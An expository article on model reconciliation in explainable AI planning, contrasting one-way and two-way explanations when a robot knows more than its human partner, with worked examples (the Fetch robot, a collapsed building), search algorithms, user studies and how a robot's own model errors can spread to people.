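# One-way and two-way explanation when a robot knows more than the person it works with

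## The robot's model, the person's model, and the two directions of communication

In robotics and automated planning, an explanation is information that a robot gives a person to help her understand what it is doing or proposes to do. Explanations are usually needed because the robot and the person have different models of the task. The robot can tell the person what she is missing, or it can hold an exchange that also takes her answers into account. Most of the research comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. "Robot" in this literature also covers software agents that have no body.

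### A robot, a commander and an old map

A collapsed building is a common test case. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, describe a team in which a robot moves through the building and a human commander directs it from outside. Suppose both start with the same blueprint, but rubble then blocks some corridors and collapsing walls open new passages. The robot discovers these changes as it goes, but the commander does not. Reporting every change would overwhelm her, since she also has the rest of the operation to run. She then asks for a photograph of a certain spot. Her map shows an obvious route there, but the robot instead heads towards what her map shows as walls.

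The robot needs a *model* to choose a route. The model describes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including each action's requirements, effects and cost. Here the starting situation includes which passages are clear, and the actions include driving between two points and clearing rubble. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an *optimal plan* is one with the lowest possible cost. By convention, a sequence that fails to reach the goal has infinite cost.

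A plan's cost and optimality depend on the model used to judge it. Write M_R for the robot's model, M_H for the model by which the commander judges the robot's plan, and C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M. The robot's detour has the lowest possible cost in M_R. In M_H the same moves run into a wall, so the detour's cost is infinite, while the route she had in mind has a low cost. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) holds that an explanation is needed when, as here, the plan is optimal in M_R but a better one seems to exist in M_H. The paper's remedy, *model reconciliation*, is to explain a plan by changing the person's model until the plan makes sense in it. An explanation is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the person's updated model.

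In the rescue demonstration, three corrections to the commander's model are enough to explain the robot's plan. Two passages she thought were closed are open, and one she thought was open is blocked. The robot could also have chosen a plan closer to her expectations, which required considerable effort to clear rubble from a corridor. The robot would then have needed to correct her only about the blocked passage.

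The robot cannot look up M_H, so it can only compare its plan with an estimate, est(M_H). Any two of M_R, M_H, est(M_H) and the actual building can differ. M_H differs from the building because the commander's map is old. M_R differs from the building if the robot mistakes a shadow for an opening, or if a ceiling comes down after the robot has passed. When an explanation is needed, it is ordinarily because M_R and M_H differ, but they can also agree while both are wrong, and then nobody asks anything until the robot gets stuck. The estimate est(M_H) differs from M_H if, say, the commander has since seen drone footage that the robot has no record of. If est(M_H) matched M_R, the robot would find nothing to explain. Even an accurate est(M_H) can differ from the building, because it reproduces the errors in the commander's outdated map.

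Chakraborti and colleagues state that the robot's model need not be the ground truth. The robot can base its explanations only on what its model contains, which may be wrong.

M_H is the commander's model of the robot and its situation, which may have little to do with how she would do the job herself. For example, she may know that she could climb over a heap of rubble and that the robot could not. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) distinguishes the true task, which neither party knows, from each party's model of itself, its model of the other and its model of the task as a whole. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) adds that it is harder for the robot to estimate what a person expects of the robot than what the person would do. When their abilities differ, an explanation needs the harder estimate, of what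 the person expects of the robot.

### What "the robot knows more" can mean

The robot may have more facts than the person. In the running example from Sakai and Nagai's survey, someone asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and watches it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The robot has information that a younger brother drank the cold one that morning, so it plans to pour a warm one over ice. One sentence about the brother would be enough to explain the trip to the pantry.

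The robot may instead know more about its own abilities. Chakraborti and colleagues open the 2017 paper with the example of the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, the robot plans to pick it up, tuck, move and put the block down. A person who does not know about the tucking expects three actions. If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 in both models, and the person wonders why it includes an extra step. In M_R the three-action plan has infinite cost, because the robot cannot move with its arm out. A single correction, that moving requires a tucked arm, is again enough.

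The robot's advantage may instead be greater computing power, which a message cannot pass on as it can facts and abilities, because computing power is not an entry in a model. A commander could receive every change in the building and still fail to see that the detour is the best route, because comparing all the routes is more than she can do in her head. The 2017 paper avoids this problem by assuming that the person can plan as well as the robot, and Sakai and Nagai likewise assume no difference in physical or computational abilities. The assumption matters because a complete explanation makes the plan optimal in the person's updated model, but only a listener who can work out the consequences of that model will notice. Chakraborti and colleagues leave listeners with other cognitive abilities to future work, and suggest modeling them as people who settle for nearly optimal plans.

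Even with these advantages, the robot can be wrong about some things. For example, it may know its own arm perfectly but be wrong about the door in front of it.

### Missing facts and false beliefs

A commander may lack a fact because she has never considered whether the robot can use its hands, or she may hold a false belief, such as being certain that a passage is closed when it is open. In one of the rescue examples in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, the commander wrongly believes that two passages are unusable and is also unaware that the robot cannot use its hands.

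The formal model does not capture this difference. A state in classical planning is the set of facts that hold, and anything outside the set counts as false, so the model cannot represent the commander having no view on a matter. In the rescue example, the correction about the hands therefore deletes "hands usable" from her starting situation, as though she had held a definite opinion. This does no harm when working out which plan she would expect, because a person who has never thought about the robot's hands will plan as if they worked.

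Whether the commander lacks a fact or holds a mistaken belief may affect whether she accepts the correction. Sakai and Nagai argue that people revise their beliefs easily when the speaker has plainly observed something they have not, but with difficulty when they hold a strong conviction, in which case they must trust the speaker fully. A commander who merely lacks a fact has no conflicting belief to give up, but one who is sure about the passage may have a reason that the robot's message has to outweigh.

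It is easier to define what a person and a robot should agree on when their beliefs are incomplete than when some are false. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, each starting with correct but incomplete information. They should end up agreeing on all the robot's facts plus all the person's. If either started with a false belief, their combined beliefs could contradict each other, and someone would have to decide who is right.

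A user can have false beliefs about the robot as well as about the surroundings. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. It sorts possible misunderstandings by whether they concern objects or actions, and whether they are general or specific to the present scene. The user may think that the robot can recognise a pineapple, which is not in its database, or that it can see a purple mug that its cameras have not picked up. She may ask it to cut an apple, which nobody has trained it to do, or to pour into a mug when, according to its model, it is not yet holding a bottle. The paper also allows for the reverse misunderstanding, in which the user asks why the robot cannot pick up the apple when in fact it can.

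### Taking account of the listener

In much of the earlier work on explaining plans, the planner justified its decisions in terms of its own model, on the assumption that this would also help the listener. In 2017 Chakraborti and colleagues called this a "soliloquy". They granted that it may help an expert debugging a system whose internals they know, but argued that for anyone else the explanation has to address the difference between the planner's model and the listener's. The point has become standard. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) and *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) restate it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) illustrates it with a physician who explains a diagnosis more technically to a colleague than to a patient.

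The argument against soliloquy establishes only that the speaker has to take account of the listener, which doesn't require dialogue. The physician can fit her words to the patient and leave without hearing an answer. Likewise, the robot in the collapsed building can consult est(M_H), choose three facts and send them to the commander, who only has to listen.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a user study, shows how easily the wish for an agent that models its listener is confused with the wish for one that can take a reply. People worked alongside an agent that described its own status, with remarks such as "I'm trying to serve a plate". The agent had no model of its teammate and treated the person's position as part of the scene's geometry. Participants wanted it to respond to their situation, for instance by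 saying "get out the way", which requires a model of the listener but no reply. They also wanted an agent that could negotiate who does which job, and that does require a reply.

### What a reply can change

The two directions are therefore best distinguished by the effect of the person's replies. In a *one-way explanation*, the robot chooses and sends information, and nothing the person says in reply changes that information or the robot's model. In a *two-way explanation*, the person's replies can change what the robot says next or what it believes about the building or about her. A system is two-way if, in the same situation, a different reply from the person would change the robot's next message, M_R or est(M_H).

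Moorman and colleagues call a method "uni-directional" when only one party's model, whether the robot's or the person's, moves towards the other's. Their term covers a robot that first questions the commander about her map and then corrects it, because M_R never changes. Under the definition used here, that exchange is two-way because her answers determine what the robot tells her. Their definition is better for asking who learns about the task, but whether telling is enough depends on whether the robot needs to hear anything back, which it may even when its own model is flawless.

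Some papers describe explanation as two-way but formalize only one direction. Sakai and Nagai describe it as genuine communication rather than a mechanical transmission of information, and note that the explainer's own internal state sometimes changes in the process, but the problem they formalize is finding information that will change the user's model. Similarly, Chakraborti and colleagues mention in one sentence of the 2017 paper that the person may instead "negotiate" in further dialogue, for example to update the robot's model, but their algorithms don't include this possibility.

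Which model a reply changes depends on its subject. A reply about what the person believes changes only est(M_H). For example, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed, she says yes, and the robot drops that item from its message. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) builds a procedure on such replies for a robot that starts without knowing the person's model. The robot makes a proposal and works out her model from her response. The procedure assumes perfect communication and truthful parties, and it treats the human model as an approximation of the robot's, so the replies do not correct M_R.

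A reply may also be about the state of the world or what the person wants, in which case M_R itself can change. Besch and colleagues describe a robot that cannot open a drawer because, according to its model, the drawer is already open. The user answers, "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the system can overwrite the entry. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) assumes that the robot's model is correct, because a robot that knew of an error would already have fixed it. That reasoning covers only known errors, and the paper acknowledges that the person may respond to an explanation by reporting an error. A reply about goals or preferences changes the problem the robot is solving, as when the commander says that she would rather have the photograph late than risk the robot under an unstable wall.

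Finally, a reply may concern the message itself. Sakai and Nagai point out that the robot has to encode its explanation in words or pictures and the person has to decode it, so what enters her model may differ from what the robot meant to convey. *Uptake* here means that the person understands what the robot said and changes her model as the robot predicted. Moorman and colleagues would check part of this by asking her to restate what the robot told her, which can show that she understood it but not whether she believes it.

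One sentence can serve several of these purposes. "But the drawer is actually closed!" reports a belief, makes a claim about the drawer, and shows that the user has understood the robot's explanation. If the robot uses it only to update est(M_H), it will conclude that she is mistaken and explain again, but if it updates M_R, it will try the handle. The right response depends on whether the robot or the user is in a better position to know about the drawer.

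### Hard cases

In a user study that Chakraborti and colleagues report, participants played the commander, judged the robot's plan against a map that they knew might differ from the robot's, and could ask for an explanation when they were unsure. If a person asks by pressing an "explain" button and the robot has only one message ready, she controls whether and when she hears it but not what it contains, so the communication is one-way. It is still one-way if a second press merely repeats the message, but a robot could also take that press as a sign that the first explanation failed. Chakraborti and colleagues describe how a robot can conclude from an unsatisfactory explanation that its estimate of the person's model, est(M_H), was wrong, and then look for more information. Used this way, the second press is a reply, though a very limited one, because the robot learns that something is wrong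 with est(M_H) but not what.

The question "Why not the other route?" makes the exchange two-way, because the robot's answer depends on which alternative the person names. The exchange may be two-way only in this limited sense. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such a question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. The robot plans again with the other route forced in and compares the result with its original plan, which can leave M_R unchanged. But the question also suggests that the other route looks passable in M_H, and a robot that records this has improved its estimate of M_H. Marfil and colleagues note in their review of the approach that if the person keeps asking questions, the robot can also learn about her preferences. By then her questions are affecting every part of the explanation, although she has made no statements.

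A robot can also learn a lot about a person who says nothing. Marfil and colleagues describe a system by Gao and colleagues in which a robot and a person share a task. The robot keeps two copies of the task graph, one for its own state and one for the person's inferred state of mind, and gives an explanation when they differ. Information flows from the person to the robot, since her actions affect what it says, but it still makes sense to call the explanation one-way because she has not replied to anything. She may not know that the robot is drawing conclusions from her movements, and she cannot correct a wrong one. In the system that Moorman and colleagues propose, the robot also notices when the person departs from its prediction, but it then tells her what it expected and what it saw and asks her to clear up the discrepancy, which makes the exchange two-way.

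Gestures are a borderline case. Zahedi and colleagues sort communication by its source and by whether it is explicit or implicit. Implicit communication means choosing one's behaviour to influence the other party's beliefs. A commander who steers the robot's camera towards a blocked doorway is replying without words only if she does it to make a point. Her behaviour may look the same if she has other reasons, so a robot that interprets behaviour will sometimes be unable to tell whether she is replying.

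The last case is a message that designers have tuned on feedback from earlier users. Several explanations of the same plan can be equally short and equally sufficient in theory, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* cites evidence that people value them differently. The theory offers no way to choose among them, but ratings from fifty earlier commanders might. Communication with those fifty was two-way, because their feedback changed the message. The fifty-first commander receives the finished message, so for her the explanation is one-way, however well it suits her. If her map differs from theirs, the robot will learn of it only if someone has given her a way to report it.

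## How a one-way explanation is computed, and what guarantees that it works

The robot in the collapsed building sent the commander only three of the changes it had found. Model reconciliation gives a way to choose those three corrections and an argument that they will be enough even if the robot never hears back from her. The argument depends on five premises.

### The model reconciliation problem

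Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the fullest statement of the problem. Write C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in a model M. The robot has a plan π* that is optimal in its own model, so C(π*, M_R) = C*(M_R). In the person's model, π* may cost more than some alternative or may fail altogether. An explanation is a set of changes E such that

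C(π*, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E),

where M_H + E is the person's model after the changes. Each change must also agree with M_R, which means that it either adds something M_R contains or removes something M_R lacks. Without this restriction, the robot could invent a pile of rubble to make its own route look better. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that dropping it would let the robot deceive people, white lies included.

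The original definition, in the 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues, was weaker. It counted any set of changes as an explanation if they narrowed the gap between the cost of π* and the cost of the best plan in the person's model. Completeness was one of four desirable properties, along with brevity, ease of computation and monotonicity (a monotonic explanation stays complete whatever else the person later learns of M_R). The commander could therefore receive an explanation and still believe a better route existed, which the 2021 definition rules out by requiring completeness.

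To count changes, the method breaks each model into elementary statements. A statement might be that a fact holds at the start, that a fact belongs to the goal, or that an action has a particular requirement, effect or cost. Each change adds or removes one statement, and the length of an explanation is the number of changes it contains. If the two models differ in k statements, the robot can choose from 2^k possible messages, including saying nothing.

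These papers use the same symbol for the person's model and the robot's estimate of it. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carries a formal planning model in her head, and that the model is a version of the robot's own planning problem that the robot attributes to her. The robot therefore computes the explanation from its estimate, est(M_H), and the guarantee requires a premise connecting est(M_H) to what she actually believes.

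### The Fetch robot worked through

The Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm before it carries a block across a room, makes a small enough problem to work through completely. In M_R, moving requires both a tucked arm and a lowered torso. The tuck action takes care of both, since the arm comes to rest on the robot's base. A separate crouch action lowers the torso and leaves the arm where it is. The person knows of the same actions, but she thinks that the robot can move in any posture and that tucking affects only the arm. The two models therefore differ in three statements:

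- the *arm rule*: moving requires a tucked arm;
- the *torso rule*: moving requires a lowered torso;
- the *tuck effect*: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Each action costs 1, so the robot's plan costs 4, and the plan that the person expects, which leaves out the tuck, costs 3. Three differences give eight possible versions of her model, few enough to check by hand.

| Corrections in the person's model | Cost of the robot's plan | Cost of the cheapest plan | Complete? | Complete whatever she learns later? |
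|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3 | no | – |
| arm rule | 4 | 4 | yes | no |
| torso rule | infinite | 4 | no | – |
| tuck effect | 4 | 3 | no | – |
| arm rule, torso rule | infinite | 5 | no | – |
| arm rule, tuck effect | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| torso rule, tuck effect | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| all three | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |

The arm rule is the one-line explanation, because it rules out the three-action plan and she can think of no other plan that costs less than 4. Telling her only the torso rule leaves her more confused. She now believes that the robot must crouch before it moves, but she sees a plan in which it never does, so a plan that had only looked wasteful now looks impossible. Telling her only about the tuck effect changes nothing, because she has no reason to want the torso lowered.

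### Four kinds of explanation

The simplest complete explanation is the full difference between the models, called a *model patch explanation* in the literature. It turns the person's model into M_R, where the plan is optimal by assumption. It has three items in Fetch but might have hundreds in a collapsed building, most of them about corridors the robot doesn't plan to use.

A *plan patch explanation* contains only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. All three Fetch differences concern moving or tucking, so here the plan patch is no shorter than the full difference. A plan patch shows the person that the plan will work, but in other problems it can include differences she didn't need to know about and still leave her believing there is a better plan. If she also believed, wrongly, that the robot could push the block across the room in one action, the plan patch wouldn't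 correct her, because the robot's plan contains no pushing. She would still think pushing was better.

The *minimally complete explanation* is the shortest complete one, which for Fetch is the arm rule. It leaves the person wrong about the other two statements, so the explanation can stop working when she later learns something else true about the robot. Suppose she reads in the manual that the robot must also lower its torso before moving. As far as she knows, tucking does not lower it, so she now expects the robot to tuck and then crouch, at a total cost of 5. The robot's plan has no crouch, so it seems to her bound to fail. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the same thing can happen when the robot explains several plans in turn, because the message about a later plan can undo an earlier explanation.

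The *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest one that avoids this. For Fetch, Sreedharan and colleagues give the torso rule and the tuck effect. This pair leaves out the arm rule, which is a complete explanation by itself, so they use the pair to show that a shortest complete explanation need not be part of a shortest monotonic one. The shortest complete explanation can never be longer than the shortest monotonic one, however. The table shows another monotonic pair, the arm rule and the tuck effect, which does include the one-line explanation. This is consistent with their result that neither kind of minimal explanation has to be unique.

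The two pairs are equally good in theory, but a person might prefer one. If she hears the torso rule and the tuck effect, she will think that crouching would have worked as well as tucking, since either plan has a cost of 4. The explanation still succeeds, because the definition requires only that no other plan have a lower cost, but she could reasonably wonder why the robot bothered to tuck its arm. The arm rule and the tuck effect don't raise that question. Sreedharan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people preferred explanations about the effects of actions to theoretically equivalent ones, but this doesn't settle the choice because both pairs contain an effect.

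Whether the extra item is worth sending depends on how long the person and the robot will work together. Teachers accept the same risk when they teach school pupils Newton's physics and leave Einstein's for college, which is reasonable if the pupil only has to predict where a ball will land.

### Searching through models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the robot uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. Each point in the search space is a possible version of the person's model, and each step makes one correction. The search starts from est(M_H) with no corrections. It repeatedly takes the candidate with the fewest corrections and computes the lowest-cost plan in it. If that plan costs the same as π*, the corrections so far are the explanation. Otherwise, the algorithm creates new candidates by adding one more correction in each possible way, skipping any model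 already examined. Because it tries smaller sets of corrections first, the first explanation it finds has the fewest corrections possible.

On Fetch, the search begins with the uncorrected model, finds the three-action plan, and then moves on to the three models with one correction each. It may try the torso rule and the tuck effect first, but it stops when it reaches the arm rule, so it examines at most four of the eight models.

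Sreedharan and colleagues speed this up by first trying corrections about actions in π* or in the rival plan that currently beats it. Suppose that the two models differ only in their actions. A correction about an action in neither plan changes neither plan's cost, so the rival would still beat π*. Any explanation must therefore include at least one correction about an action in one of the two plans. Fetch is too small to benefit, since all three differences concern actions in these plans.

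The search for a monotonic explanation starts instead from M_R and looks for the largest set of corrections that the robot can leave out while keeping the plan optimal, however many of them the person later discovers. The remaining corrections form the explanation. Fetch can leave out the arm rule or the torso rule, but not both, and it can't leave out the tuck effect. This produces the two pairs in the table. If leaving out a set of corrections means the plan is no longer optimal, the algorithm can ignore every larger set that contains it. On four test problems with 1,024 possible models each, the algorithm therefore had to expand only 32 to 128 models.

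Even so, the calculation is slow, because testing one candidate model means solving a whole planning problem to optimality. Sreedharan and colleagues ran the search on standard test problems, making each "person's model" by deleting requirements and effects at random from the robot's. In the block-stacking problems, the models differed in ten statements. The shortest complete explanations had two or three items, and the monotonic ones had three to five. In the delivery problems, which had five differences, both kinds needed four or five items, so there was almost nothing to leave out. The search time can grow very quickly with the number of differences. Going from three differences to ten increased it from 2 seconds to 48 for one block-stacking problem, but from 18 seconds to nearly two hours for another, which is too long for a commander waiting to hear why the robot is heading for a wall.

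They therefore offer an approximation that replaces the optimality test with three quicker checks. The plan must work in the updated model. Either it must have a lower cost there than it did before the update, or the plan the person expected must now fail. Each action in the plan must also contribute something that a later step needs. In two of the delivery problems, the approximation took about 36 seconds and returned three corrections, while the exact search took almost 100 seconds and returned five. The approximation's explanations were shorter because they were incomplete, so a person who received one could still have a better plan in mind.

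*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) uses logic instead of searching through planning models. It represents what the robot knows and what the person knows as two sets of formulas. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together, checks whether the plan is possible and whether the person's formulas rule out any shorter plan that reaches the goal. If plans are compared only by their number of actions, ruling out every shorter plan is enough to prove that the plan is optimal.

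For some robots, no algorithm can always complete the optimality test. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies machines that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as a car that chooses when to brake while its speed varies. Planning for such systems is undecidable in general, so when a planner fails to find a plan, there may be no way to tell whether one exists. It may also be impossible to prove that no better plan exists. Sarwar uses model reconciliation for a different purpose, to show a person why a problem she thinks is solvable has no solution. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* defines model reconciliation broadly enough to include this use, with optimality as only one of the properties that the robot and the person might need to agree on.

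### Why no reply is needed

The guarantee for a complete explanation depends on these premises:

- π* is optimal in M_R.
- est(M_H) matches M_H wherever a mismatch could change how π* compares with other plans.
- The robot and the person share a vocabulary, so that a correction means the same thing to both.
- The person makes exactly the changes in E.
- She judges plans by whether they are optimal, and she can tell.

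The search returns E only if π* is optimal in est(M_H) + E. Suppose the estimate is accurate in the parts that affect whether π* is optimal, the robot and the person share a vocabulary, and she makes exactly the changes in E. Then π* is also optimal in M_H + E, the model she has after listening. She judges plans by optimality and can find no better one, so she has no reason to object. This argument doesn't require the robot to hear anything from her.

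An explanation always exists because π* is optimal in M_R. Applying every difference between the two models turns est(M_H) into M_R, so a search through the finite set of differences must succeed by the time it has applied them all. In practice it usually succeeds much earlier.

The same premise also rules out a subtler failure. Suppose the robot, short of time, has planned a long detour, although M_R contains a quick passage that the commander's map shows as closed. Some true corrections about the detour could make it optimal on her map, as long as the robot doesn't mention the passage. Every statement in the message would agree with M_R, but she would wrongly believe that the robot had found the best route. Only the requirement that π* be optimal in M_R prevents this.

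The robot's estimate of the person's model doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that the robot sends the arm rule to a person who, unknown to the robot, has already heard of the tuck effect. The message still works, as the table shows. If she has instead already heard of the torso rule, the message fails. A monotonic explanation would have worked in either case, because it works whether she learns the other true statements after the message or already knew them. It protects against underestimating how much of M_R she knows, but not against a false belief that the robot never suspected, such as the belief about pushing. Conformant explanations, which work for every model that the robot thinks she might have, further relax the premise that the robot knows her model. Besch and colleagues consider that premise unrealistic in assistive robotics, because it would be cumbersome for the user to supply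 her whole model.

Sreedharan and colleagues simplify the vocabulary problem by assuming that each action in one model corresponds to an action in the other. If the person has never heard of crouching, her model gets a dummy version of it with requirements that can never be met. This handles missing actions when both parties would describe the task in similar terms. But as Sreedharan and colleagues note in their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, many systems that learn from data develop internal representations that may have no direct translation into human terms. A robot that uses such representations might be unable to tell the person why it tucks its arm, even if it has the exact reason in its own model.

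The person can depart from E by taking in less than the robot said or by inferring more than it said. The two monotonic pairs for Fetch differ in what happens when she takes in less. If she hears the torso rule and the tuck effect but takes in only the torso rule, the plan looks impossible to her, which is worse than if the robot had said nothing. If she hears the arm rule and the tuck effect, taking in only one of them either explains the plan or leaves her where she started. The second pair is therefore safer to send to someone who may miss part of the message, though the two are equal under the theory. A thoughtful listener can also infer too much. If she is told only the arm rule, she might correctly infer that the torso has to come down as well, and the one-line explanation would then fail.

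Allowing the robot's plan to be slightly worse than optimal would extend the guarantee to people who settle for nearly optimal plans. If the person has just one alternative in mind, the robot's plan only has to be better than that alternative, which may take fewer corrections. With either change, the robot still doesn't know how well a particular person reasons. In the same book, Sreedharan and colleagues concede that the field is far from modeling people's limited reasoning accurately.

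### Agreement with the robot, true or false

None of the five premises requires M_R to match the actual building, so they guarantee only that the person will come to agree with M_R about this plan. Suppose the robot mistakes a shadow for an opening, and the commander's old map correctly shows a wall there. The robot tells her that the passage is open, she changes her map, and the route becomes optimal in her model. The explanation is complete even though it replaced her true belief with a false one.

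*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* excludes such cases by assuming that the robot's knowledge is correct and complete and that only the person's can contain errors. Sreedharan and colleagues do not assume this, but their formal account does not cover dialogue that might correct the robot. Requiring every change to agree with M_R ensures that the robot is sincere, but not that M_R is correct.

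The agreement also covers only the plan being explained. After the one-line explanation, the person still believes that the Fetch can drive safely with its torso raised. This does no harm while she watches the robot carry out its own plan, but if she takes over the controls, the robot may topple. Sreedharan and colleagues include a photograph of a Fetch whose head was fractured in an accident, as an example of the damage a mistaken model can cause.

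### Tests with people

Chakraborti and colleagues tested these explanations in two studies built around the collapsed building. In one, participants played the robot. Each saw a true map with a planned route next to a teammate's faulty map, and had to annotate the faulty map so that the route would be valid and optimal there. Each did this for 12 plans. Twelve participants received only these instructions, and ten others were also told to use as little information as they could. All were students recruited by email. The researchers discarded the data of another five who had misread the instructions.

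Most participants who weren't told to be brief marked every difference between the maps, while most of those told to be brief gave minimally complete explanations. Few in either group gave plan patches. Chakraborti and colleagues had wrongly predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details without being told to. They suggest that people included these details because the full list of differences was short and nobody was under time pressure. The study therefore supports the claim that people can and will construct minimally complete explanations when they need to be brief, but it doesn't show that they prefer them otherwise.

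Most participants agreed that map corrections were necessary to explain their plans, but they were less sure that corrections were sufficient, and many added comments. Some compared the costs of the routes, and some argued against a particular route the teammate might have expected. Others left out corrections the teammate could work out by watching, since anyone who sees the robot drive through a supposedly blocked corridor will conclude that it is clear. Most explanations were map annotations, as expected, because the researchers had told participants to annotate maps and had shown them how. The comments are probably better evidence of what people felt was missing.

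In the other study, 27 participants played the commander and could ask for an explanation. For each of 12 maps, they had to say whether the robot's route was optimal or merely workable. Explanations appeared as changes to their own map, and they could pass if they were still unsure. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. They also believed they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although the study contained none. Their scores determined a bonus of up to $10.

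On half the maps, the robot proposed its own best route and randomly gave a full difference, a minimally complete explanation or a plan patch. The plan patches were modified to also address one route the participant might have expected. On the other maps, the robot could instead propose a compromise or a route that was already optimal on the participant's map.

The researchers report that people who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly" right. They recognised optimal routes after complete explanations. On the four or five maps where a plan patch could not prove optimality (the paper gives both numbers), they generally drew only the conclusion that the patch supported. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The accuracy results exclude people who didn't ask, because the researchers thought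 they might have been working from a model other than the map in front of them. The study therefore does not compare people who had an explanation with people who had none.

People's decisions about when to ask are harder to reconcile with the theory. They asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already optimal on their own map, and failed to ask about 40 per cent of the time when it wasn't. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the threatened 400-point penalty may have prompted the requests that were unnecessary under the theory. The missing requests are more puzzling. An explanation took 5 points off the score, and a right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. The researchers attribute the missing requests mostly to the limits of human reasoning,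 in that people didn't notice a better route on their map. Some people may have trusted the robot, although growing trust would probably have led to fewer requests over the session, and requests didn't decline.

In an earlier report on the same studies, Chakraborti and colleagues add that participants fell into two clusters, one much more cautious than the other, so a robot would have to learn which kind of person it is dealing with to decide how much to explain. They also report that, on average, the robot's best routes cost 5.5 and needed explanations of 2.5 items. Routes that matched the participants' expectations needed no explanation but cost 16, nearly three times as much.

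Most of the premises held in the second study because the researchers designed it that way. They gave participants the maps, so the robot's estimate of what participants believed was accurate unless someone assumed something different about the building. A picture of a map needs little shared vocabulary, and the interface made the corrections for the participants. Scoring treated the robot's map as correct, so nobody could lose points by believing a mistaken robot. That left the study to test whether people could judge a route on a corrected map. When they thought to ask, they mostly could on small maps with two or three corrections.

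## When the robot's own model is wrong

A complete explanation brings the person into agreement with the robot, so it can pass on errors in the robot's model, M_R, as easily as facts. Only something outside M_R, such as a collision or a person who knows better, can reveal such an error.

### The premise that the robot is right

Work on model reconciliation usually assumes that the robot's model is correct. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* defends this assumption on the grounds that a robot would already have corrected any error it knew of. That is fair for errors the robot can both find and fix, but a robot that has mistaken a shadow for an opening has no reason to doubt its map and so won't correct it.

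A robot can also know that it is wrong somewhere without knowing where. If about 5 in every 100 entries on its past maps were false, it should expect a similar share of false entries on the current one, but it can't tell which entries to change. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after the author who believes every sentence in her book and still apologises in the preface for its mistakes. Similarly, a robot whose wheels have slipped may know that its recorded position is wrong but not what the right one is. In all these cases, a person's reply might help the robot correct an error it cannot correct alone.

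*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* allows for such a reply, but its formal definitions do not include one. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) has the same limitation. It treats explanation as a Markov decision process, in which each action moves a system from one state to another with some probability. The states are possible versions of the person's model, and the actions are the facts the robot can tell her. An error report would have to change the robot's model, M_R, which stays fixed throughout.

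Other research does use people's knowledge to correct machines, and Zahedi and colleagues survey some of it. In one project, researchers compared human and machine predictions of whether offenders would reoffend, and used the differences to improve the machine's model. Zahedi and colleagues point out that part of the difficulty is deciding how and when to use what people contribute. A robot that accepted every objection would replace its own errors with the person's.

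### How telling spreads an error

An example from the papers on progressive explanation shows how much damage one false statement can do. Amy wants to go shopping, and Monica wants to explain why they should go to the park instead. Monica tells her that the car is ready, the rain will stop, and today is a holiday, so the shops are closed. In the 2019 version, a shopping trip has a cost of 5, or 1 with a car and good weather, but is impossible on a holiday. The park has a cost of 9 with a car and good weather. The three statements make the park the best plan in Amy's model, so the explanation is complete.

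Now suppose that Monica has misread the calendar and Amy has the date right. Monica's two true statements would have made shopping even more attractive, but Amy also accepts her false statement about the date, which rules shopping out. The friends go to the park at a cost of 9 when they could have gone shopping at a cost of 1.

When the commander's map correctly shows a wall where the robot sees an opening, her surprise at the robot's route is the only sign that one of them is mistaken. If she accepts the robot's correction, she stops being surprised, and she may send a second team the same way. If the robot later asks her whether the passage is open, she will say yes, because the robot told her so. A robot that treats her answer as confirmation is counting its own evidence twice. To get her independent opinion, the robot has to ask her about the passage before telling her what it sees there.

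The corrections that explain a plan may also be wrong more often than the robot's other beliefs. A planner looks for the most efficient route, so the plan tends to use an opening the robot wrongly believes is there, but to avoid a wall it wrongly believes is there. The plan is therefore more likely to depend on the robot's overoptimistic errors, which the robot then has to explain to a commander who doesn't share them.

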